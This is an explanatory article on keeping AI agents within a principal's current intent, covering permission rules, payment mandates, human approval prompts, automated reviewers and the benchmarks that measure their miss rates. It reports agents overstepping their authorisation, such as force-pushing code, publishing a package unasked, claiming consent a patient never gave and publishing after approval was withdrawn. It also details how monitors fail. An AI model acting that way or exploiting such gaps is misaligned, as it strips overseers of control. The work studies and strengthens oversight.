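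The approved description can't be edited, and a cryptographic fingerprint would reveal any alteration. This stops an agent from quietly widening its own authority, but it also stops the manager from adding "except this client's" to the text on Saturday. She would have to tell somebody about the exception, either by having it recorded in the mission's log or by approving a new mission.

She might prefer to end the mission altogether. *AAuth now has a mission layer*, a post on the McGuinness blog about an earlier version of the draft, warns that revoking a mission can't guarantee that a running agent stops. Whether it stops depends on how long its tokens last, whether services support revocation and how the agent runs. If a service checks only a token's expiry time, an agent with a one-hour token could keep closing accounts for up to an hour after the manager withdrew her permission.

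Other proposals add information about purpose to OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one program act for a user in another. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), also an Internet-Draft, covers how to convey human oversight requirements when agents use existing services. *Mission-Bound OAuth*, on the McGuinness blog, would record each mission centrally and let somebody end the mission independently of any token. The manager could then withdraw authority for the weekend's closures in one place, without tracking down each token.

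### Signed payment mandates

Payment systems have a particularly detailed version of time-limited and purpose-bound authority, because shops and banks need evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open specification for purchases by AI agents. Under version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase signs a mandate in advance:

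1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the product, the permitted shops and the budget.
2. An interface that doesn't rely on an AI model shows them to the user. If the user agrees, the interface produces a signed "open" mandate that only this agent can use.
3. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and presents both.
4. Ordinary software at the shop and the payment companies checks the purchase against the conditions. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a condition that the software doesn't recognise counts as a failure.

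This gives much tighter control than a rule like `bank close *`. An agent that misunderstands the request can't buy a different product or exceed the budget. After a successful purchase, it generally can't reuse the mandate, although AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows users to authorise repeat payments. The user normally answers only one question, at the start, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that a shop can bring the user back to confirm if it isn't sure it can meet the request.

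The expiry date is optional. AP2 recommends the shortest period that will let the agent finish the task, and the sample mandate in *Agent Authorization* lasts an hour. But some tasks could take weeks, such as AP2's example of buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. If the user buys the shoes elsewhere in the meantime and forgets about the agent, the mandate will still authorise a second pair. The shop will see a genuine signature, the right product and an acceptable price. *Agent Authorization* describes how to create and check a mandate but gives no procedure for withdrawing one.

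The signature on an AP2 mandate proves only that the user agreed to the conditions when signing, though AP2 presents its mandates as verifiable proof of what the user intended. If the manager had signed a similar mandate on Friday for inactive accounts, valid until 9 a.m. on Monday, the client's small accounts would have met every condition.

### How the law treats a human agent's authority

Agency law ties authority to the present more closely than any of these systems, because actual authority depends on what the agent, when acting, reasonably believes the principal wants. A permission check also happens when the agent acts, but it compares the action with an earlier decision.

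If the manager had given the weekend's work to a human assistant with a password to the account system, he would lose his authority to close those accounts when her message about the client arrived on Saturday, but his password would still work. Claude Code's allow rule is like the password. It determines what the agent can do, and the manager's message doesn't change it.

If the assistant forgot her rule about large accounts, he could hardly argue that his belief was reasonable, because she had told him what she wanted. The case is less clear for an agent that lost the same rule through compaction, because its software removed the text. The allow rule permits the closure in both cases.

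If the manager tells nobody about her promise, the law and the permission rule may give the same result, because an assistant who has no sign of the change keeps his authority. But if he saw a note of the promise in her diary, his authority could end, whereas an allow rule would stay in force even if the agent had read the note.

The legal test is hard to build into software. A court can decide afterwards, from evidence of what an assistant knew, whether his belief was reasonable, but software has to decide before the account closes, usually with less evidence. What a model can reasonably believe also depends on what its developers put in the prompt. An agent that cannot read the manager's diary could meet the test more easily than one that can, although the agent with access would be more likely to keep her promise.

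## Asking a person to approve each action

A principal answers an approval prompt just before the agent acts, so her answer, unlike a permission rule, can reflect what she wants now, including things she has told nobody. If the manager's agent asks on Sunday whether to close one of the client's small accounts, she can say no, even though the agent doesn't know about her promise. But she has to recognise the account, and she may miss it if this is the agent's two-hundredth question of the weekend.

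### What the prompt shows

For a shell command, Claude Code shows a short description, the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?", according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. The user can answer yes or no, and can often choose "don't ask again". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 agent systems and found that most ask about single commands or calls. Some accept only a yes or a no, while others let the user edit the action or attach comments.

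The manager might see the description "Close inactive account" above the command `bank close 4417`. The prompt identifies the account only by number, so to judge the command she has to find out whose account it is, how much money it holds and why the agent considers it inactive. Then she has to connect the customer with Saturday's phone call.

Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from an approval prompt that an action is wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To refuse, she would have to remember her restriction and know how the agent made the file.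 *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports, found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

The effect of an answer also depends on how the product handles it. In Claude Code, the user can usually attach a comment to a yes or a no. If the manager answers "Yes" and adds "but leave this client's accounts open", the software closes the account and only then passes her comment to the model. If she answers "No" with the same comment, the account stays open and the model receives the comment as her reason.

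### Why attention wears down

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge found it ironic to install a machine because it does a job better than a person, and then ask the person to check that it is working properly.

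An approval prompt at least requires a response, but most requests should be approved, so a person who approves everything is usually right and rarely causes harm by doing so. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue. Many people avoid the prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

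People who do get prompts approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Testing whether they still read them would require including a command they ought to refuse.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic did this in the study it published that month. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with Claude Code. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but were not told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

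The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 that the reviewer had let through, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

People also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions got longer, from about 17% early on to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. The testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have included more of those who clicked fastest.

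A bad command in the test environment couldn't harm the testers' own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Willison finds it entirely believable that people stop paying attention to constant requests, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

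The study's implications for changes of intent are less clear, because the planted commands were dangerous rather than outdated. A competent programmer can often recognise a destructive command from its text, but `bank close 4417` looks just like the closures the manager wanted on Friday, so she might do even worse than the testers. She might do much better if the prompt named the client, because she made the promise herself.

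### How little an approval may tell

Suppose 5% of the actions an agent proposes are outdated, meaning the principal once wanted them but no longer does. Suppose also that the person answering the prompts refuses 13.6% of the outdated actions and 3% of the rest. These refusal rates are borrowed only for illustration. The first is the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands, and the second is the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject.

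Out of 1,000 proposed actions, 50 are outdated, and the person approves about 43 of those. She also approves about 922 of the other 950. The chance that an approved action is outdated is therefore:

(0.05 × 0.864) / (0.05 × 0.864 + 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.045

Her approval lowers the chance that an action is outdated only from 5% to about 4.5%, because she approves nearly everything. The agent learns more from a refusal, since about 19% of the actions she refuses are outdated, nearly four times the original share. If she refuses only 5% of outdated actions, as the tired testers did with dangerous ones, her approval lowers the chance from 5% to just 4.9%.

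### Approving a plan instead

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. The company takes this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one choice, and a plan contains 16 independent choices, the chance that she objects to at least one is:

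1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39

So people could reject 39% of plans without paying any more attention to each choice. The rejection rates also don't show whether users were right to object. Some users may just have been refining a request they had left vague.

Even so, reviewing a plan seems a better way to check most of what the manager wants. On Friday she could read that the agent will close accounts idle for two years, treat automatic interest payments as inactivity and define "large" by balance. She could correct all three decisions at once, whereas hundreds of prompts listing account numbers might never reveal even one of these decisions.

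*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced developers already work this way. The researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from their own company, Microsoft. The developers monitored agents and reviewed the results, but also set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

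The manager approves the plan too early, on Friday, and makes her promise on Saturday, so she can't take the promise into account when she approves. A prompt for each closure comes late enough but shows her too little. Showing her the remaining closures on Saturday evening, grouped by customer, would probably work better. She would see the client's name once, with three accounts under it, while there was still time to keep them open.

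### Checking what an agent has done

According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), agents usually work from start to finish before asking for confirmation, so the user inspects only the result.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people oversee an agent. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants worked with the agent on set tasks and could read a record of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

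The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. But the flowchart may have done worst because it makes the process look tidy, and participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the process looked reasonable.

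For the last study, they built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when people accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8. The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and the estimate of the overall change in confidence is also very uncertain. The interface helped people find errors faster, in about 230 seconds rather than 271.

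The green ticks beside the requirements may explain some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so an unmet requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it. An approval prompt that repeats the agent's description of an action has the same weakness.

People also changed their criteria as they worked. Some added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and others wanted the results in a different format. One participant asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed the agent had found only five of the six, and decided five was enough. The aquarium charged Washington state residents less, but the agent assumed the visiting family lived outside the state. Only two participants noticed, and both asked for the resident price.

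A prompt that shows a person something to react to and lets her reply can therefore help her work out what she wants, as well as test an action against an intent she already has. When Magentic-UI asked for approval, some participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting its proposal.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that badly designed prompts are only part of the problem, because "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging its actions and anticipating their effects. Because the agent does the work, she gets less practice and over time becomes less able to spot mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that some developers in Dhanorkar's interviews treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would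 do.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Such summaries would make users even less likely to look closely.

The short-term part of this argument is well supported, including by the testers' decline within a session. The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Much of it comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

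Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, focus on what people need before they can intervene. They list four conditions: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. The manager may have a working "No" button but lack the first two, because she doesn't know how the agent defines "inactive" and can't see whose account it is about to close.

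Passi and Singh think companies concentrate on intervention partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The user may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it. If the manager approves `bank close 4417` without recognising the account, the record will show that she authorised it. Their fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory, so applying it to a bank is an extrapolation. Passi is also an author of the Mitchell paper and the developer interviews, so the three works are not fully independent.

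Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and the workplace. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's, or review related actions in batches. Employers could schedule breaks, split the reviewing among several people, and plant errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

Some of these remedies work better than others when intent changes. Asking the manager "Which customers' accounts do you want to keep open?" before showing her any list might well remind her of the promise. But a rested colleague who takes over the prompts on Sunday could be alert and still approve all three closures, because only the manager knows about the promise.

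### Better prompts, and fewer of them

People may judge requests well if prompts show them the right information, and Hossain and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
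|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last interface quoted the user's restriction and showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may have helped further, but the estimated gain of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the facts were rearranged.

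With these rates, and 5% of actions outdated as before, approval would lower the chance of an outdated action to about 3.1% with the short description and 1.5% with the best interface. But these estimates are probably too optimistic for everyday use. Even with the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. They made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests deserved refusal. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. At the median speeds, the manager would also need about 3.7 hours to judge 400 closures with the best interface and 1.8 hours with the short description.

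Quoting the original instruction in the approval prompt would help most when the agent has lost that instruction. If the agent had forgotten the "ask me" rule, a prompt that repeated the rule and gave the account's balance would show the manager what was wrong. If she had changed her mind without telling the agent, quoting her instruction could mislead her, because the inactive account would match Friday's request to close inactive accounts. She would need to see the customer's name, and perhaps the date of the last contact, to recognize why the closure was no longer acceptable.

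Mitchell and colleagues think better tools are necessary but not enough, because a tired person still has to read the explanation, which may be wrong. Asking for fewer approvals deals with the tiredness more directly. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software decide the cases it can and send people the uncertain ones. Anthropic has gone further and made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans, and in October 2026 it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

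Fewer prompts should let people give each one more attention, but a person or program has to choose which actions still need approval. Closing account 4417 is routine and matches the recorded instruction, so software that flags dangerous or uncertain actions would not flag it. The manager would then not be asked about the closure, though it was the one prompt that only she could have answered correctly.

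## Automated review of an agent's actions

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired as a person does, and in Anthropic's test it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. It also lets agents run unattended for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. One engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. On an overnight run like that, the reviewer makes most of the decisions that a person would otherwise have been prompted to make.

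### From a proposed action to a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes one reviewer in detail. Suppose the manager's agent runs in auto mode, and she never saved a rule that allows closures. On Sunday the agent proposes `bank close 4417`, which would close one of the client's small accounts.

1. The software checks the permission rules, and none of them matches.
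2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project folder, run without review. A closure is neither, so the software sends it to the reviewer, as it does with most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
3. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the proposed command. The software removes everything the agent wrote in its own words, including its reasoning, and the results of its tool calls.
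4. In the first stage, the reviewer gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't object, the command runs.
5. If it objects, the same model reads the same text again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully. The second answer decides.

The agent normally keeps running after a block. It receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current guide to permission modes, the run now continues without the blocked action.

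It isn't clear whether the reviewer would block the closure of account 4417. The manager asked for closures, but the reviewer's instructions are strict about details the agent filled in itself. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation because the user may have meant another job. The manager didn't name any accounts either, so the reviewer might block this closure and, for the same reason, the other 399.

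### Why the reviewer reads the user's messages

Anthropic removes the agent's reasoning from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool results because they include web pages and files that strangers wrote, some of which may contain instructions meant to hijack a model.

Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. A reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the deletion is a disaster or exactly what the user requested. When Anthropic instead added the agent's messages and the tool results, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond what users wanted.

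The user's messages are therefore the reviewer's main evidence of intent, and they allow it to follow many of the changes the user states. Only the user can lift a limit stated in the conversation, and the agent's judgement that a condition has been met doesn't count. If the manager wrote "close nothing more until I've spoken to the client", the agent couldn't decide for itself that they had spoken.

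### What the reviewer blocks and misses

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted (which Anthropic calls "overeager" actions), and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
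|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can clear acceptable actions but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It reduces the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from about 850 wrongly blocked actions in 10,000 to about 40. But it raises the false-negative rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

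The 17% comes to about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm nobody noticed. If the manager's agent closed account 4417 and she never found out, the closure wouldn't appear in such a set.

Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is imperfect because a model graded the sessions and because people who chose auto mode, which wasn't yet the default, may have been doing different work.

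### When something looks like consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, after one user wrote "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. The user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

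Agents themselves make the same mistake of assuming authorisation they were not given. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tells graders not to accept a question, "however enthusiastic", or earlier approval of similar work as authorisation. In one of its examples, a user asks how to publish a software package and the agent publishes it. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, includes a case in which a patient allowed an agent to sign a consent form for one primary care office. The agent later told a wheelchair clinic that the patient had signed a consent for the clinic's own evaluation.

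In all these cases, the consent never covered the action, but the manager's instruction to "close inactive accounts" did cover account 4417 on Friday. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) studied eight agents already in use and found that permission a user had properly given could remain usable after the circumstances behind it had changed. Matching permissions more closely to particular actions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A reviewer that never mistook a vague remark for consent would still find consent to the closure in the manager's first message.

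### Figures from Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar reviewer, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The reviewer can open files in the user's project before deciding on an action, so it can check what a script contains. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, and on invented cases of rarer dangers.

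In use, Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The 4% counts every block, including correct ones, while Anthropic's 0.4% counts only acceptable actions that its reviewer wrongly blocked, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Gomes and McPeak give no false-negative rate, so their figures show that the reviewer rarely interrupts users but reveal little about how often it allows actions it should block.

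*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which OpenAI says approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Claw Times reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests.

### Why independent tests find many more misses

Outside researchers have measured much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches. The requests are ordinary but often vague, such as to clean up "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. The jobs the user may cancel are next to similar ones that belong to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode should have blocked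 142 of them but let through 115 of those 142, or 81.0%.

Part of that figure comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file, it often edited the project file that listed the files instead, and edits inside the project skip review. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately focused their test on the boundary of what the user allowed.

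*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 requests. The three reviewers let through between 54% and 93% of the actions that the answer key marked as going beyond what the user had allowed. But of the 143 actions marked this way, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One such rule was that the user could delete only their own files, although the request didn't mention ownership.

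Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

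Both kinds of error fell at once. Making a reviewer stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind but increases the other, so the missing information was probably the main problem. The agents also improved. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, they never proposed an action beyond those limits. These results show the best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users would forget some of their own rules.

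Using a stronger model as the reviewer helped much less. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second-stage review, and the software blocks the action when there is no verdict.

The difference between 17% and 81% therefore has several causes. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that a person had recognised as going too far, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the danger was visible in the command. In AmPermBench, the reviewer must separate two nearly identical commands using a rule that it often hasn't been told. The benchmark also counts file edits that never reached the reviewer. Neither rate measures how often a reviewer would catch an outdated closure, but AmPermBench is closer to the manager's situation because the right and wrong commands look alike in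 both.

### A stated change that the reviewer can't apply

The results from Yang and colleagues also show a problem in the easier case, in which the manager does type "leave this client's accounts open". The reviewer sees her message and the command `bank close 4417`, but it can't tell whose account 4417 is because the software removed the earlier lookup result that contained that information.

Job numbers cause the same difficulty. In a separate comparison of ten reviewer setups, stating the user's limits reduced misses from 58% to 9% overall. But for jobs cancelled by number, reviewers given those limits still missed 60% without tool results, compared with 4% with them. Tool results made no such difference when the limits were unstated, because knowing who owns a job doesn't help a reviewer that has no rule about owners.

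The manager could avoid the problem by listing the three account numbers in her message. Letting the reviewer read tool results would also help, but it would expose the reviewer to the untrusted text that Anthropic wanted to keep out.

A reviewer may also approve an action that it rates as lacking permission. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible, which could easily seem true of closing one small account.

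### Two managers who sent the same messages

Suppose two managers at the bank, Anna and Beth, send their agents identical requests on Friday. The agents find the same accounts and take the same steps. On Saturday, Beth promises the client that its accounts will stay open, but tells nobody at the bank. On Sunday, each agent proposes `bank close 4417`.

Let *x* be everything the reviewer can see, and *V*(*x*) its verdict. Because Anna's and Beth's cases look the same to the reviewer,

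*x*<sub>Anna</sub> = *x*<sub>Beth</sub>, so *V*(*x*<sub>Anna</sub>) = *V*(*x*<sub>Beth</sub>)

Nothing in the reviewer's input distinguishes Anna's case from Beth's, so either verdict will be wrong for one of them. "Allow" is wrong for Beth, and "block" is wrong for Anna. A more intelligent reviewer would have the same problem.

Real models sometimes give different answers to the same input. Gomes and McPeak looked for cases that their reviewer allowed six times and blocked four times, which they took as a sign of unclear instructions. If the reviewer allows the closure with probability *p*, its false-negative rate for Beth is *p* and its false-positive rate for Anna is 1 − *p*, so the two rates add up to 1. The chance that it gets both cases right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most a quarter.

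*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests like this, in which an agent should carry out one and refuse the other. The models acted as agents rather than reviewers, but the same reasoning applies. When the two requests looked identical, the models carried out both in 55% of pairs. They got both right in 5.8% of pairs, and the researchers attribute those successes to random variation.

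A designer can still choose which kind of mistake the reviewer makes. If the reviewer can't tell the 400 closures apart, and three of them would break Beth's promise, blocking them all prevents three bad closures but also blocks 397 others unnecessarily. That is worthwhile only if one broken promise does more harm than about 132 unnecessary blocks. For an action such as deleting the only copy of a database, a general block may well be justified, and it would protect Beth even if the reviewer didn't detect that she had changed her mind.

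### What would tell the two cases apart

To treat Anna and Beth differently, the reviewer needs information that differs between them. Beth's calendar might contain "call with client, Saturday noon". This shows that they spoke, but the client could equally have asked her to hurry up and close the accounts. If the client rang without an appointment, there may be no entry. The reviewer would also have to read about Beth's medical appointments and private plans to find one ambiguous line.

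An email could be much clearer, for instance if the client wrote on Saturday evening to thank her for keeping the accounts open. But the reviewer would have to search her correspondence, including messages from customers who never agreed to the search. A false message could also block legitimate work or, worse, appear to authorise an action.

A company can reduce both drawbacks with a hook that looks up one fact and passes only that fact to the reviewer. In Claude Code, a hook that runs after a tool call can attach a note to the result, and the reviewer reads the note as information from the application. If Beth logged the call, the note might show that the bank has spoken to this customer in the past two days, which would be a good reason to block the closure and ask.

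Asking Beth would be the most reliable method, since she knows what she promised, and it requires no access to her private records. But asking her about every closure would take up her attention and bring back the hundreds of prompts that the reviewer was supposed to replace.

New information also has to come from a source that reflects the change. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an agent and its reviewer searched the same memory store, which still contained a revoked policy. Although the reviewer asked its own question, both received the revoked policy in all 810 runs. In one version of the test, the agent made an unsafe decision in 360 runs, and the reviewer agreed with 294 of those decisions.

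*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined approvals withdrawn after an agent had read them. In one condition, nobody told the agent about the withdrawal, and the publishing software checked only that the files were consistent. Three of the five models published without permission in all four of their runs. The other two published nothing, because of errors, request limits or failed checks. The paper's stricter software checks the approval itself at the moment of publication. It would catch a recorded withdrawal, but Beth did not record one.

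Even with the right information, models often make the wrong decision. When Siu and colleagues labelled the source of each document and listed what the user was allowed to do, the share of pairs that models got right rose from 5.8% to 49%. The models still failed to carry out 37% of the permitted requests. The reason they gave most often was that the material seemed sensitive. A reviewer that read Beth's email might similarly block closures for Anna just because the accounts belonged to an important client.

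### When one agent hands work to another

An agent can start subagents, helper agents that each do part of a task. Suppose the manager's agent divides the 400 accounts among four subagents and gives each one the instruction "Close the accounts in this file." In a subagent's conversation, that instruction appears where the user's message normally goes. A reviewer that saw only this conversation would treat every closure in the file as ordered by the user. It wouldn't have the manager's "ask me" rule, because the first agent left it out of the instruction.

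Claude Code therefore reviews the work at three points. Before a subagent starts, the reviewer checks its instruction, while it is still possible to tell that the first agent chose the instruction and the user did not. This is the best opportunity to notice that the "ask me" rule is missing. While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the first agent's. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer examines what it did before the first agent reads its report.

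The last check was designed mainly to catch a subagent that picks up hostile instructions while working. If the reviewer finds a problem, the first agent still receives the subagent's report, with a warning at the top. In the manager's case, the warning would come after the accounts had closed.

Handoffs also make a stated change harder to pass on. If the manager types her exception an hour after the four subagents have started, only the first agent receives it. The check on the original instruction has already happened, and its result was correct at the time. Unless the first agent stops the subagents or forwards her message, they will keep working from Friday's request, and the reviewer checking their actions may have only that request to compare them against.

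## When the agent should ask, and when people step in

Asking the manager about all 400 closures would bring back the stream of approval prompts, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. The manager can also intervene without being asked, but only if she remembers the agent is running.

### What can trigger a question

| Trigger | The agent asks when | Does an unstated change set it off? |
|---|---|---|
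| Uncertainty | It isn't confident that an action is right | Only if some clue reaches the agent |
| Stakes | A mistake would be expensive | No, though the question may reveal the change by luck |
| Irreversibility | Nobody could undo the action | No, with the same exception |
| Repeated blocks | A reviewer keeps refusing its actions | Only if the reviewer has a clue that the agent lacks |
| Time since last contact | It has heard nothing from the principal for a set period | No, but the question comes anyway |

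Closing account 4417 looks routine, so it would probably set off only the clock. The agent is confident and out of date.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out how confident an agent should be before it acts alone. Suppose a question costs the person *c*<sub>ℓ</sub>, a wrong action costs *c*<sub>w</sub>, and the person always knows the right answer. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being right is below:

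*τ* = 1 − *c*<sub>ℓ</sub>/*c*<sub>w</sub>

If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should ask when it is less than 75% sure.

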